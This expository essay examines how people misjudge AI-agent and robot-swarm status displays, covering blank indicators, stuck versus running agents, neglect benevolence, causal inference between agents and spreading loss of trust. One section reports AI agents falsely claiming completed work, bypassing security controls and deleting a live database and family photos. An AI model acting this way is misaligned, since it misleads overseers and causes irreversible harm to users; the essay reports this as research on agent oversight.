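These studies come closer to P7 and P9's situation than most research on charts, but their participants never had to work out that a value was absent because it could not exist. Both research teams began with complete data and deleted values at random, so every gap was, in Codd's terms, missing but applicable. Song and Szafir had also told their participants that some data were missing. Later work has mostly refined how estimates are drawn. Sarma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Use of Uncertainty Visualisations for Imputations of Data*, compared averages, confidence intervals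 and probability curves, among other styles. *To Measure What Isn't There* (2025) still lists realism and generalizability among the challenges for evaluations in this field.

### The unlit lamp at Three Mile Island

A blank can also falsely reassure people. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, as it was meant to, but stuck open when the pressure fell and let cooling water escape. The valve's indicator light in the control room was off, and the operators believed the valve was shut. The President's Commission on the accident found in its October 1979 report that the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent.

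The lamp was dark whether the valve had closed or had stuck after receiving the signal, so it had the same fault as the empty square. By Bayes' rule, the dark lamp gave the reactor's operators no reason to change what they already believed about such valves. If one valve in 50 sticks, the chance of a leak is still 2 percent when the lamp is dark. A sensor that measured the valve's position would have given a different reading in each case, so it could have changed their minds.

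The lamp was only part of the cause. The President's Commission also blamed some of the staff's decisions and their deficient training, which had left them unprepared for what happened.

The operators took an unlit warning lamp to mean a return to normal, while the two roboticists took empty squares to mean failure, probably because they expected different things. A warning lamp is normally off, but a row of squares looks like a checklist, where every box should end up filled. Teaching people to worry less about blanks might have corrected P7 and P9, but it would be a poor general remedy because it would have made the operators' mistake more likely.

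## Misjudging work that is still under way

Most empty marks fill eventually, unlike the base station's squares. On the farm, the south drone's second circle will fill when the drone finishes searching its photographs, but not if the drone has crashed into a hedge. An observer can't tell which is the case from a single glance, but gets a little more evidence with every minute of watching.

An agent is stuck if it will not finish without help. Blocked and failed agents are stuck, while agents that are running or waiting their turn are not. People can mistake either kind for the other. For example, a neighbor watching crop-spraying drones may decide that a drone that is still searching is stuck and restart it, losing its work so far. Or the neighbor may assume that a crashed drone is still searching, and half the field goes unsprayed.

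### What a long silence is worth

How much a silence means depends on how long the task normally takes. Suppose that a share q of all searches get stuck and never finish, and that S(t) is the share of healthy searches still running after t minutes. By Bayes' rule:

P(stuck | no result after t) = q / (q + (1 − q) × S(t))

With invented numbers, in which 5 percent of searches get stuck, the farmer's reasoning would go like this:

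| Minutes since the start | Healthy searches still running | Chance that the drone is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 20 | 50% | 10% |
| 30 | 10% | 34% |
| 40 | 1% | 84% |

The farmer can reasonably wait at 20 minutes but should go and look at 40. A grid of circles does not show how long a search normally takes, so a neighbor who thinks it takes five minutes will interfere too early, and one who thinks it takes two hours will leave a crashed drone in the hedge.

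Silence is weaker evidence that an agent is stuck when healthy jobs vary a lot in length. If one healthy job in five runs past 40 minutes, an agent that is still silent at that point has only a 21 percent chance of being stuck. AI agents' jobs often vary this way. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use such agents daily. The interviewees found waits very hard to predict, and one said that an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

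Pu and colleagues also tried using a language model to predict how long each wait would last from the first signs of a run. The predictions were too inaccurate to use, tended to be too long, and depended heavily on the model and platform. The researchers suspect that the waits are hard to predict because agents, unlike compilers, branch and backtrack as they reason. If so, users may not learn how long to wait for an agent even with experience.

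### Why waiting can help a swarm

Interfering with an agent that is functioning properly usually wastes some work, and with a robot swarm it can also make the result worse. A swarm is a large group of simple robots that coordinate by reacting to their neighbors, for example by steering in the same direction. After a command, the swarm needs time to settle, and until then it may look disorderly even though nothing is wrong.

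Research on separate robots has mostly used the idea of neglect tolerance, which is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance suffers. This assumes that neglect can only do harm. Neglect benevolence is the property that a swarm may perform better if the operator waits before giving the next command. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, gave the idea a formal definition. For a swarm that is heading for one goal when the operator wants to send it to another, the total time to the new goal is:

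T(t) = t + C(x(t))

Here t is the time at which the operator gives the command, x(t) is the state of the swarm at that time, and C is the time the swarm then needs to reach the new goal. The swarm shows neglect benevolence if the total time T(t), including the wait, is less than T(0) for some t > 0, so a wait of t minutes has to save more than t minutes afterwards. Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, gives a definition that applies to any measure of performance. A state is neglect benevolent if giving the command in that state lowers performance, and a system is neglect benevolent if it has at least one such state.

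Waiting can save time. Suppose a swarm travels together in a straight line toward a goal 100 meters away. Its speed in meters per minute equals its remaining distance in meters, so it slows down as it gets closer. As it sets off, the operator decides that it should stop 10 meters short of the old goal. If arriving means getting within 1 meter, a swarm d meters from its goal needs ln(d) minutes to arrive.

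| Command given after | Distance to new goal at that time | Further time needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 90 m | 4.5 min | 4.5 min |
| 1 min | 26.8 m | 3.3 min | 4.3 min |
| 2 min | 3.5 m | 1.3 min | 3.3 min |
| 2.3 min | 0 m | 0 min | 2.3 min |
| 3 min | 5.0 m | 1.6 min | 4.6 min |

A swarm that gets the command at once slows down early for the nearer goal. If the operator holds off, the swarm keeps the speed suited to the farther goal and reaches the new one on the way, in about half the time. But if the operator waits three minutes, the swarm overshoots and does worse than it would have with an immediate command. Waiting would also slow the swarm if the new goal were 10 meters beyond the old one. It would get there in 4.7 minutes with an immediate command and in 5.3 minutes total with a command after 2.3 minutes, so neglect benevolence doesn't always justify waiting.

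The example is a linear system, meaning that its rate of change is proportional to its distance from the goal. Nagavalli and colleagues proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for finding the best time to act. In one formation change that Sycara shows, a command at 10.0 seconds came too early, and the best time was 20.6 seconds. In another case, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, while a later command brought them all there. Thome (2014), in a poster also titled *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, demonstrated the effect on real wheeled robots.

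People can't easily see the best moment to give a swarm a command. Calculating it means working out how long the swarm would take to settle after commands given at many different times. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, suggests estimating it instead from the time since the last command, how accurate the robots' headings are and how well the robots are holding together. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* that people can also learn to approximate it.

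### Forty robots and a delayed picture

The idea of neglect benevolence came from an earlier experiment with human operators. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues gave 21 people from the Pittsburgh area ten minutes of training. Each person then steered 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-meter field to search for 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm found few targets.

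The main command set the robots' direction of travel. Each robot received that direction with a random error, then corrected its heading by repeatedly averaging it with its neighbors' headings, so a connected group would gradually line up. Every new direction introduced new errors, so an operator who saw a disorderly swarm and kept correcting it could prevent it from lining up. A separate spacing command pulled distant robots together and pushed crowded ones apart.

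Everyone did the task under three conditions. In one, the picture was live. In another, signals took 10 seconds each way, so operators waited 20 seconds to see the effect of a command. The third had the same delay but added a predictive display, which drew a pale shadow ahead of each robot to show where it would be if it kept its heading and speed. The forecast reached up to 20 seconds ahead of the delayed picture, or 10 meters of travel, but stopped where the operator's latest command would take effect.

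| Average per person | Live picture | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands issued | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |

Connectivity here is calculated from the links between neighboring robots. It is zero if the swarm has split into separate groups, and it rises as the swarm becomes more tightly linked. With the delay, operators issued about a third fewer commands and connectivity rose by about a third. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence, because operators who had to wait for results gave the swarm more time to settle.

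But the better-connected swarm found fewer targets, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). The delay made operators wait and gave them an outdated picture, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of waiting from the harm of old information. A cleaner test would keep the picture live and make operators pause between commands.

The predictive display comes closest to such a test. With it, commands and connectivity stayed near their levels in the plain delay condition, while the number of targets found rose most of the way back to its level in the live condition. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but in a group of 21 that doesn't show the two conditions were equal. The recovery suggests that outdated information caused much of the loss. Even so, people found the most targets in the condition where they issued the most commands, so the experiment has no case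 where waiting more raised the score.

Walker and colleagues also did not ask people why they intervened. Someone who sends a second command after five seconds may think that the first one failed, or may have chosen a different part of the field to search. The drop from 27.81 commands to 17.76 therefore doesn't show how many commands were misjudgments. Under delay, operators often sent the spacing command before they could see what a change of direction had done, even when they had the chance to wait. They sent it more than 20 seconds after the change in only 27 percent of cases.

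Whether an early command counts as a mistake depends on what the operator wants from the swarm. People who often used the spacing command covered more ground but steered less accurately than people who seldom used it, and both groups found similar numbers of targets.

The damage from a bad command also depends on how much control the operator has. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019), in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, simulated a swarm modeled on honeybees and an operator who kept directing it toward a site surrounded by traps. The swarm lost at least 80 percent of its robots when the operator had strong influence, but no more than 21 percent when the influence was weaker. With weaker influence, the robots' own rules for exploring protected most of them from an operator who had less information about the field than they did.

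### A frozen agent that looks busy

The opposite error, taking a stuck agent for a working one, is easier to find in research on AI agents. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, a Carnegie Mellon study, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people, most of them frequent chatbot users, use such agents for the first time. Each participant attempted two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, with OpenAI's Operator or a rival product, Manus, both of which can operate a web browser for the user.

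Fourteen of the 31 users ran into at least one operational error, for example when a website's bot defenses blocked the agent. Operator usually froze then without an error message, and many users did not notice the problem. One said afterwards, "I didn't realize it was failing". Those who did see that progress had stopped often guessed at the reason, blaming websites for being incompatible with Operator, their own computers' security settings, or themselves.

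A user who misunderstands why the agent has stopped may try the wrong fix, such as changing the security settings or rewriting their instructions, while the website goes on blocking the agent. The users' guesses about the cause were reasonable, since a frozen browser window looks the same whatever has stopped it.

Shome and colleagues say that "many" users missed errors but do not give a number. People working alone might do worse than the participants, because the interviewer regularly asked participants what they thought was happening and probed further when an agent stopped, which would have alerted some of them. The share of participants who met an error also reflects only two products at one time, and OpenAI has since merged Operator into another product.

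Sometimes the agent had stopped because it needed the user to act. Operator repeatedly asked people who were making slides to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides. Some thought it wanted them to make the slides themselves, and one complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". In Codd's terms, the slides were missing but applicable. The agent was ready to make them once the users signed in.

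Users disagreed about whether agents should send more frequent updates. Some wanted progress reports so that they could supervise the agent and feel confident in it. Others, including one participant who found the stream of messages "almost an overwhelming amount of information", wanted only the finished product. That participant also saw Operator "circling" on a slide website it could not control, and later regretted not stepping in to help.

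Users who wanted more messages and users who wanted fewer both found the agents' logs hard to read, because the important steps were hard to pick out from dense, uniform text. Letting users choose how many messages they see would therefore solve only part of the problem. A log can keep growing while the agent repeats the same steps without getting closer to finishing, so readers need a way to check progress against evidence, such as the number of finished slides.

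Robot operators also overlook failures when they are busy. Sycara describes an experiment in which people used a team of robots to search for victims and had to keep the robots working. People with an alarm panel that listed every robot reporting a failure repaired faults and found victims sooner than those without one. The faults in a follow-up experiment included a frozen video feed and a robot whose position on the map had stopped updating, both of which can leave a normal-looking picture on the screen. But an alarm like this works only if the system reports its own failures, which Operator generally did not do.

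### Watching, leaving and missing the end

Many waits for AI agents last only a minute or two, which makes it hard to decide whether to keep watching. Ten of the 12 people whom Pu and colleagues interviewed often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the running record of the agent's reasoning illegible. One person regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it. People can thus mistake a finished agent for one that is still working. This error wastes only time, but it may happen many times a day.

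Eleven of the 12 switched to other work during waits, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. To see whether a better use of the wait would keep people on the task, Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a side chat that reads the agent's run as it happens. It lists decisions the agent has made without being told to and suggests ideas to explore. Sixteen people then made short videos or web tools with an agent, once with Sidecar and once without:

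| During waits | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of a wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Waits in which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Share of waiting time spent on other tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Median rating of mental demand (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six participants used Sidecar's lists to spot unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One of them said that without Sidecar, they didn't understand what the agent was building until they saw the result. Using Sidecar was more mentally demanding, partly because participants had more to think about and partly because they had to relate its suggestions to the agent's work.

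People switched away more when making videos than when making web tools. They could watch a web tool's code accumulate, but the platform showed little besides a spinner until a video was ready. A spinner that keeps turning after the work has stopped has the same fault as an empty circle.

The experiment measured where people's attention went but did not test whether they could tell a stuck run from a healthy one. Someone who stays on the tab has a better chance of noticing a problem but may still misread it. All 16 participants worked at a large technology company and had used agents before, so the first-time users in the Carnegie Mellon study are a better guide to what newcomers understand.

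### Which failures people expect to notice

User complaints suggest that agents running without making progress are a familiar problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 163,487 posts from Reddit communities about AI tools and identified 6,623 reports of agents handling a task in ways their users did not expect. The largest of 23 categories, with 15.4 percent of the reports, was agents that kept running without getting anywhere. One user wrote that an agent had apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

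Posts like these can't show how common the problem is, because people write about what annoys them and can only report what they have noticed. So Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short stories illustrating five of the categories and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Of the 17 who rated endless or idle running, 11 had experienced it.

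Across the 23 categories, people expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). This doesn't mean that stuck agents are especially hard to spot. The categories that Mittal and colleagues single out as both serious and hard to notice include bypassing security controls, taking drastic actions without asking, and falsely reporting completed work. False reports are a particular problem for anyone reading a status display, because the display can then show a task as done when the agent never did it. In one of the survey's stories, a coding agent said it had created a file, but the file was empty.

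The ratings are also based on written stories that describe the failure, whereas real users have to discover it themselves. People who said they had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible, perhaps because experience had taught them the signs. But people who experienced a failure without noticing it would say it had never happened to them, which would produce the same pattern.

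In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 incidents from two public databases. In 38 of them, people could not tell what an agent was doing, had done or would do next. In one of these, a user asked Claude Cowork, an AI agent made by Anthropic, to tidy a computer desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. The databases collect cases that drew public attention, so 38 out of 695 is not an estimate of how often users lose track of their agents.

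The lesson of giving a swarm time to settle applies only partly to AI agents. Waiting on a swarm risks a slower search, but an AI agent may be doing something irreversible during the wait. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The swarm operators with delayed pictures needed more than twice as long to see the effect of a single command.

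## Why one agent's success is taken to imply another's

If the north drone has sent its map, the farmer can safely assume that it also took its photographs and found the weeds, because it could not have made the map otherwise. The same filled circle is much weaker evidence about the south drone. P4 made this riskier kind of inference, from one row of the display to another, when they took Agent 3's finished chain as a sign that the other robots had finished theirs.

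Whether agent A's success is evidence of agent B's depends on two probabilities. P(B) is the chance that B succeeds, as judged by someone who doesn't yet know how A did. P(B | A) is the chance that B succeeds given that A has succeeded. A's success is evidence of B's if P(B | A) is higher than P(B), no evidence if the two are equal, and evidence against B's success if P(B | A) is lower.

### Five relations between two agents

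All of the following relations could exist on the farm, and the grid of circles would look the same under each:

| Relation | Example | Effect of A's success on B's chances |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered tasks | The ground robot (B) needs the south drone's map (A) | Raises them |
| Work handed over | The south drone (B) does some of the north drone's computing (A) | Lowers them if B needed the time itself, otherwise leaves them unchanged |
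| Shared resource | Both drones need the only spare battery | Lowers them |
| Shared cause | Both drones send their maps through one radio mast | Raises them, unless the reader already knows the state of the mast |
| None | Each drone photographs its own half of the field | Leaves them unchanged |

Even when one agent's task strictly depends on another's, success at the earlier task does not guarantee success at the later one. Suppose the south drone sends its map on 80 percent of days, and the ground robot sprays successfully on 90 percent of the days when it has a map. Before hearing about the map, the farmer should put the chance of successful spraying at 72 percent. Once the farmer learns that the map has arrived, the chance rises to 90 percent, so spraying still fails on one in ten of those days. Only the reverse inference is certain, because a robot that has sprayed from the map must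 have received it.

When one agent hands work to another, it matters which one is helping. If the north drone finishes the south drone's computing, the south drone is more likely to succeed.

When agents share a resource, one agent's success can also be evidence for or against another's. Two drones competing for one battery can't both have it. But if a farmer doesn't know how many batteries are charged, the north drone's success may suggest that there are plenty, which makes the other drone's success more likely too. The supply of batteries is then a shared cause of both outcomes.

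### Two drones and one radio mast

A shared cause is the relation that most easily justifies P4's kind of inference. In an example with invented numbers, the mast works on 80 percent of days. Each drone has a 95 percent chance of sending its map on days when the mast works and a 20 percent chance on other days. Nothing connects the drones except the mast.

P(B) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80

P(A and B) = 0.8 × 0.95² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.73

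P(B | A) = 0.73 / 0.80 = 0.91

| What the farmer knows | Chance that the south drone has sent its map |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% |
| The north drone has sent its map | 91% |
| The north drone has failed to send its map | 35% |
| The mast is working | 95% |
| The mast is working and the north drone has sent its map | 95% |

The north drone's success is useful only as a clue to whether the mast is working. Once the farmer knows that it is, the drone's success adds no information. Statisticians say that the cause "screens off" one effect from the other. This follows from the causal Markov condition, under which, once we know a variable's direct causes, nothing else helps to predict it except its own effects.

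P4 had to judge a whole team, which is harder than judging one other agent. If four drones used this mast and one was known to have sent its map, the chance that the other three had all sent theirs would be 81 percent, up from 69 percent before that success was known. So even with a strong shared cause, a farmer who took one success as proof of the rest would be wrong about one time in five. If nothing linked the drones and each had an 80 percent chance of success, the other three would all succeed only 51 percent of the time.

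### Four eligible robots and one finished chain

Of the four eligible robots in the run that P4 misread, only Agent 3 finished its science chain. Half-charged batteries delayed Agents 1 and 6, and Agent 1 took twice as long as Agent 0 on the second navigation task. Bae and colleagues attribute Agent 5's trouble to a different robot.

Agent 5 had handed the analysis of its data to Agent 4, which then had to send the results to the base station. The shortest route ran through either Agent 8 or Agent 1. Agent 4's links to both were weak, and it could not relay the data in the time available, between 23 and 27 seconds on the timeline.

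The robots were certainly cooperating. Agent 4 worked for Agent 5, and Agent 0 took over one of Agent 4's navigation tasks. This account does not involve Agent 3. But the robots helped only particular robots with particular tasks, and this help made Agent 5's result depend on Agent 4's radio. One participant asked why the scheduler had sent the task to Agent 4 instead of Agent 0 or 2. The display did not explain this.

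The ten agents did all plan from shared information, so a breakdown in sharing it could have spoiled several robots' work at once. Agent 3's success was some evidence against such a breakdown. However, the display showed no synchronization warning for this run, so anyone who had checked it was like the farmer who knows that the mast is working. The remaining uncertainties were local to each robot, such as its battery charge and its radio links.

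A single run can't establish P(B | A) for MOSAIC. Over hundreds of runs, robots might well tend to succeed together, because good radio conditions help most of them. P4's idea could then be right as a tendency and still be wrong about this run.

### Letting one effect predict another

Psychologists have often tested whether people respect screening off, and have usually found that people don't. Rehder and Burnett (2002), in *Inferring Unobserved Category Features With Causal Knowledge*, taught 54 people about invented categories such as Lake Victoria Shrimp. Each category had four features, and each feature occurred in 75 percent of the category's members. One group of participants also learned that the first feature caused the other three. In the shrimp, a large amount of a neurotransmitter caused a long-lasting flight response, a faster sleep cycle and a high body weight.

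Participants then saw descriptions of individual members with one feature hidden and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be present. When the hidden feature was one of the three effects, this group's average ratings were:

| Other effects present | Cause present | Cause absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.5 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 80.9 | 24.5 |
| 2 | 92.8 | 32.9 |

The numbers in each column should be equal under the Markov condition. People relied heavily on the cause, as they should have, but they also treated each extra effect as evidence for the missing effect.

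Another group learned nothing about causes, and its ratings also rose with the number of features present, from 37.4 with none to 73.7 with all three. People seem to expect a category member that is typical in some ways to be typical in others. A status display may encourage a similar expectation because it lists the agents in identical rows as members of one team.

A third group studied 48 examples instead of an explanation. In those examples, the three effects were almost unrelated after controlling for their cause. Studying the examples didn't make people more discriminating, and their ratings rose even more steeply with the number of features, from 24.2 to 94.0. If the same holds for dashboards, someone could watch many runs without learning which agents are independent.

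Rehder has since proposed an explanation based on limited mental effort, called the mutation sampler. In this model, people judge a system by imagining some of its possible states. They would reach the correct probabilities if they imagined thousands, but they stop after a dozen or so. They also tend to start from a state that looks plausible at a glance, with everything present or everything absent, so they give these two extremes too much weight. Rehder's earlier paper *Beyond Markov* found that a preference for all-or-nothing states fitted people's answers better than a rival model in which information leaks through a cause that should block it.

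*A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) tested an unusual prediction of the model on 112 students. They learned about four variables in economics, meteorology or sociology, where one variable caused two others and each of those two influenced a fourth. For half of the students, every link made its effect more likely. When these students were told the state of the first variable, they rated the likelihood of one of its effects an average of 9.6 points higher out of 100 if the other effect was present than if it was absent, although the correct difference is zero.

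For the rest, one of the last two links worked the other way (for example, high retirement savings prevented high job mobility). No combination of values for the four variables agreed with all four links, so people had no natural place to start. The unwanted difference shrank to about 2.5 points and was not statistically significant.

A person who thinks about a robot team in this way would start by assuming that all the robots finished or that none did, and one finished robot would count in favor of the first assumption. The person would have to revise either assumption in several steps to reach a mixed result such as MOSAIC's, in which one chain was complete, one was partial and two never started.

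### An error or a sensible guess?

People may have good reasons to violate the Markov condition. It applies to the system as it really is, and they may suspect that the experimenter's description leaves something out. In *Mechanistic beliefs determine adherence to the Markov property in causal reasoning*, Park and Sloman (2013) ran three experiments in which a cause produced its effects through either the same mechanism or different ones. People used one effect to predict the other more often when the mechanism was the same.

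Johnson and Ahn (2017), in *Causal Mechanisms*, explain the result with an example about smoking. Smoking can damage a person's lungs and strain their finances by separate routes. If we already know that Lisa smokes, we learn nothing more about her lungs from her money troubles, and people tend to judge such cases correctly. But damage to her blood vessels is a clue to the state of her lungs, because smoking may harm both by damaging cells, and smokers vary in how much cell damage they have. In effect, people add cell damage to the diagram as a hidden step, and given that step their inference is correct.

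The farm's mast could contain a hidden step too. A farmer who knows only that the mast has power doesn't know whether its antenna is pointing the right way, so the north drone's map is still evidence about the south drone's. It would stop being evidence only if "the mast is working" covered everything the two drones share.

People's beliefs about where faults arise also matter. In *Agents and Causes*, Mayrhofer and Waldmann (2015) proposed that people attribute errors to whichever party they regard as active, and found that this affected how far people's predictions departed from the Markov condition. Similarly, a dashboard user who thinks a central controller sends out instructions may expect a fault in the controller to affect every agent, while one who thinks each agent fetches its own instructions may expect separate faults.

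Neither explanation accounts for all the results. The mutation sampler does not represent how a cause works, so by itself it cannot explain why people distinguish shared from separate mechanisms. Rehder's inhibitory link was further along the diagram than the two links that people might have suspected of sharing a mechanism. Those two links had not changed, so people should still have suspected a shared mechanism, yet the effect almost disappeared. People probably use both the shortcut and their beliefs about mechanisms, in proportions that depend on how much they know.

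Rehder also notes that when people can consider only a few states, the shortcut of starting from likely ones makes their judgments more accurate overall, although it produces these particular errors.

### What could have led P4 astray

P4's phrase "in tandem" describes a mechanism, which fits Park and Sloman's account. If the robots had worked as one unit, with every science chain waiting on the same step, one finished chain would have been good evidence that the others were finished too. On this reading, P4 reasoned well from a false belief about how MOSAIC divides work, and would have answered correctly if that belief had been corrected.

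This is less certain because P4 brought up working in tandem in the interview at the end of the session, not during the task, when Bae and colleagues heard P4 work through Agent 3's chain and answer "yes". P4 may have been reporting the original reasoning, or may have found a reason for an answer that came from a quick all-or-nothing impression. Bae and colleagues also report the mistake only in P4's first scenario, whereas P7 and P9 made theirs in all three. If P4 had firmly believed this about the team, P4 should have made the mistake again whenever some robots finished and others didn't.

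The differences measured in the laboratory are also too small to explain P4's answer by themselves. In these experiments, one extra effect moved ratings by about 10 points, whereas P4 gave an unqualified "yes" about the team on the basis of one finished robot. The all-or-nothing tendency may have made that answer attractive, but something else must have made it seem settled, perhaps the belief about working in tandem or the need to write down an answer.

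An experimenter could help distinguish the two explanations by teaching readers that each robot's science depends on its own battery and links, checking that they understood, and then asking them to predict one robot's result from another's. If readers who knew every cause the robots share still raised their estimate for one robot after learning that another had succeeded, the shortcut would be the more likely explanation.

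### Missing a dependency that exists

Readers can also treat agents as separate when one depends on another. Someone who looks only at Agent 5's row will see an unfinished chain and may send an engineer to inspect Agent 5, even though the problem was in Agent 4's links. MOSAIC Viewer puts an asterisk on tasks that one robot does for another, but Bae and colleagues acknowledge that a transferred task is not obvious at first sight. The user has to open a pop-up label to see whose task it is. A timeline can show who did the work, with one row per robot, or what was done, with one row per task. Bae and colleagues found that either alone made it hard to trace a failure through a transferred task.

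People in the causal experiments also made a related error. If a map is late because either the drone or the mast has failed, learning that the mast is down should make the farmer less suspicious of the drone. Psychologists call this explaining away, and Rehder reports that people do it, but much less than they should. A farmer with the same habit would go looking for a crashed drone even after finding that the mast was down. The mutation sampler predicts this error too, since a person who gives too much weight to the possibility that everything has failed will keep suspecting the drone. The same mental shortcut can also make people see connections that don't exist.

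Readers can also miss a dependency between AI agents working as a team. Suppose a company thinks a supplier is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent, and asks two agents to check. Each agent is right 80 percent of the time, and both report that the supplier is solvent. If they worked independently, the chance that they are right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94 percent. If both relied on the same web page and could only be right or wrong together, the chance is still 80 percent. A reader who sees only two ticks on a display can't tell which figure applies.

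Specialists also have trouble with such connections. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers struggle to find the root causes of failures in teams of language-model agents. According to *XAgen* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), people with varied technical backgrounds now build their own agent workflows, whose failures can be hard to observe, understand or correct. Interviews with 12 practitioners for that paper revealed mismatches between existing debugging tools and users' needs.

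### How people interpret several AI agents together

Seeing more of the agents' work might help people notice both false and overlooked connections, but it also gives them more to interpret. Pareek, Govers, Kollerup and colleagues (2026), in *Sensemaking in Multi-Agent LLM Interfaces*, studied how users interpret what such systems reveal. Participants looked up information and solved logic problems using five versions of an interface, each combining different choices about how to show the agents' process. The researchers compared participants' mental models, the cues they took as signs of transparency or trustworthiness, and their views on whether seeing more of the process was worth the effort.

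Pareek and colleagues describe a "Goldilocks" level of transparency that depends on the task, what the interface lets people do, and the user's expertise and general trust in AI. Participants had to balance seeing the process, having enough information to judge the answer, and the mental effort of following it all.

When people judge whether one agent depends on another, the kind of detail they see probably matters more than the amount. A full transcript of two agents at work may make it hard to find the one line showing that both opened the same web page, while a short note that they used the same source would be enough. The study was qualitative, so it is better suited to showing which cues people use than to measuring how often those cues mislead them about a connection between agents.

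The 13 early adopters in *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026), who build multi-agent systems, variously described transparency as a matter of reproducing results, debugging, setting boundaries, visualizing the system or auditing it. Even a complete record that lets an auditor check each agent's actions may leave an office worker unsure whether one agent's tick has any bearing on the next agent's.

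## How a fault in one component lowers trust in the others

P4 saw one robot succeed and assumed that the rest had too. Psychologists have studied the opposite case far more, in which one part of a system fails and people have to decide how much to trust the other parts. They call each part a component, which can be a drone, an alarm on a gauge or the lighting control for one room.

Suppose component i develops a fault, and ΔTⱼ is the change this causes in a person's trust in component j. Researchers distinguish two strategies:

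- Component-specific trust: ΔTⱼ = 0 for every component other than i. The person judges each component on its own performance.
- System-wide trust: ΔTⱼ ≠ 0 for other components too. The person treats the components as one unit, at least to some extent.

The term "system-wide trust" covers any spread of lost trust from a faulty component to others. It applies to people who distrust every component equally after a fault, and also to people who lose most of their trust in the faulty component and a little in its neighbors. Studies usually find the second, milder pattern, which researchers call a "pull-down".

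### From a pasteurization plant to cockpit gauges

The earliest experiments found component-specific trust, meaning that people's trust in one component could change while their trust in the others stayed the same. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes how Lee and Moray (1992, 1994) had people run a simulated pasteurization plant with three subsystems, which they could control by hand or leave to automation. One subsystem occasionally failed to act, and the other two worked perfectly.

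Later experiments with gauges found the opposite. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people watched two gauges during a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had an automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants seemed to merge their experience of both aids into a single estimate of the system's reliability. Keller and Rice's 2010 journal article used reliabilities of 100, 85 or 75 percent, according to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016).

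If people merge aids by simply averaging their reliability, they would judge a perfect aid to be 87.5 percent reliable when it is paired with one that is right 75 percent of the time. More perfect aids should dilute the effect. With seven perfect aids and one that is right 70 percent of the time, the average is 96 percent, so people should hardly notice a difference.

Rice and Geels (2010) used four gauges, with three perfect aids and one imperfect one. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) used eight, and one of the aids was either 70 or 100 percent reliable. In both experiments, one poor aid still lowered trust in the rest. Either people change what they do when average reliability drops by a few points, or they give a fault more weight than simple averaging would.

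The kind of fault also affects how much trust falls. An aid can give a false alarm, warning of a problem that isn't there, or it can miss a real one. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, compared these errors using eight gauges, each with its own aid. One aid was right 70 percent of the time, and the other seven were always right. They measured compliance, which is acting on an alarm, and reliance, which is assuming that all is well when there is no alarm. Both kinds of error made people less willing to depend on the seven perfect aids, but false alarms had a larger effect on both measures. This may be because a false alarm interrupts people, while they may never notice a miss.

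Trust may have stayed specific to each component in the pasteurization plant because participants used the system for longer. Lopez and colleagues point out that Lee and Moray's studies ran over several days, whereas most participants in this field use a system for about an hour. They also suggest that people who are short of time or doing several tasks at once may have to treat the automation as a single unit. But workload can't be the whole explanation, because Rice and Geels gave their participants only one task, and a fault in one component still lowered trust in the others.

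### Four drones, one of them inaccurate

One inaccurate agent can lower people's trust in accurate ones. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) had participants supervise four simulated drones whose software classified targets as enemy or friendly. When one drone was inaccurate and participants received performance information, they checked the software's classifications more often, spent longer on the checks and made less accurate decisions. They also rated the other drones as less trustworthy, although these were right every time and didn't need checking.

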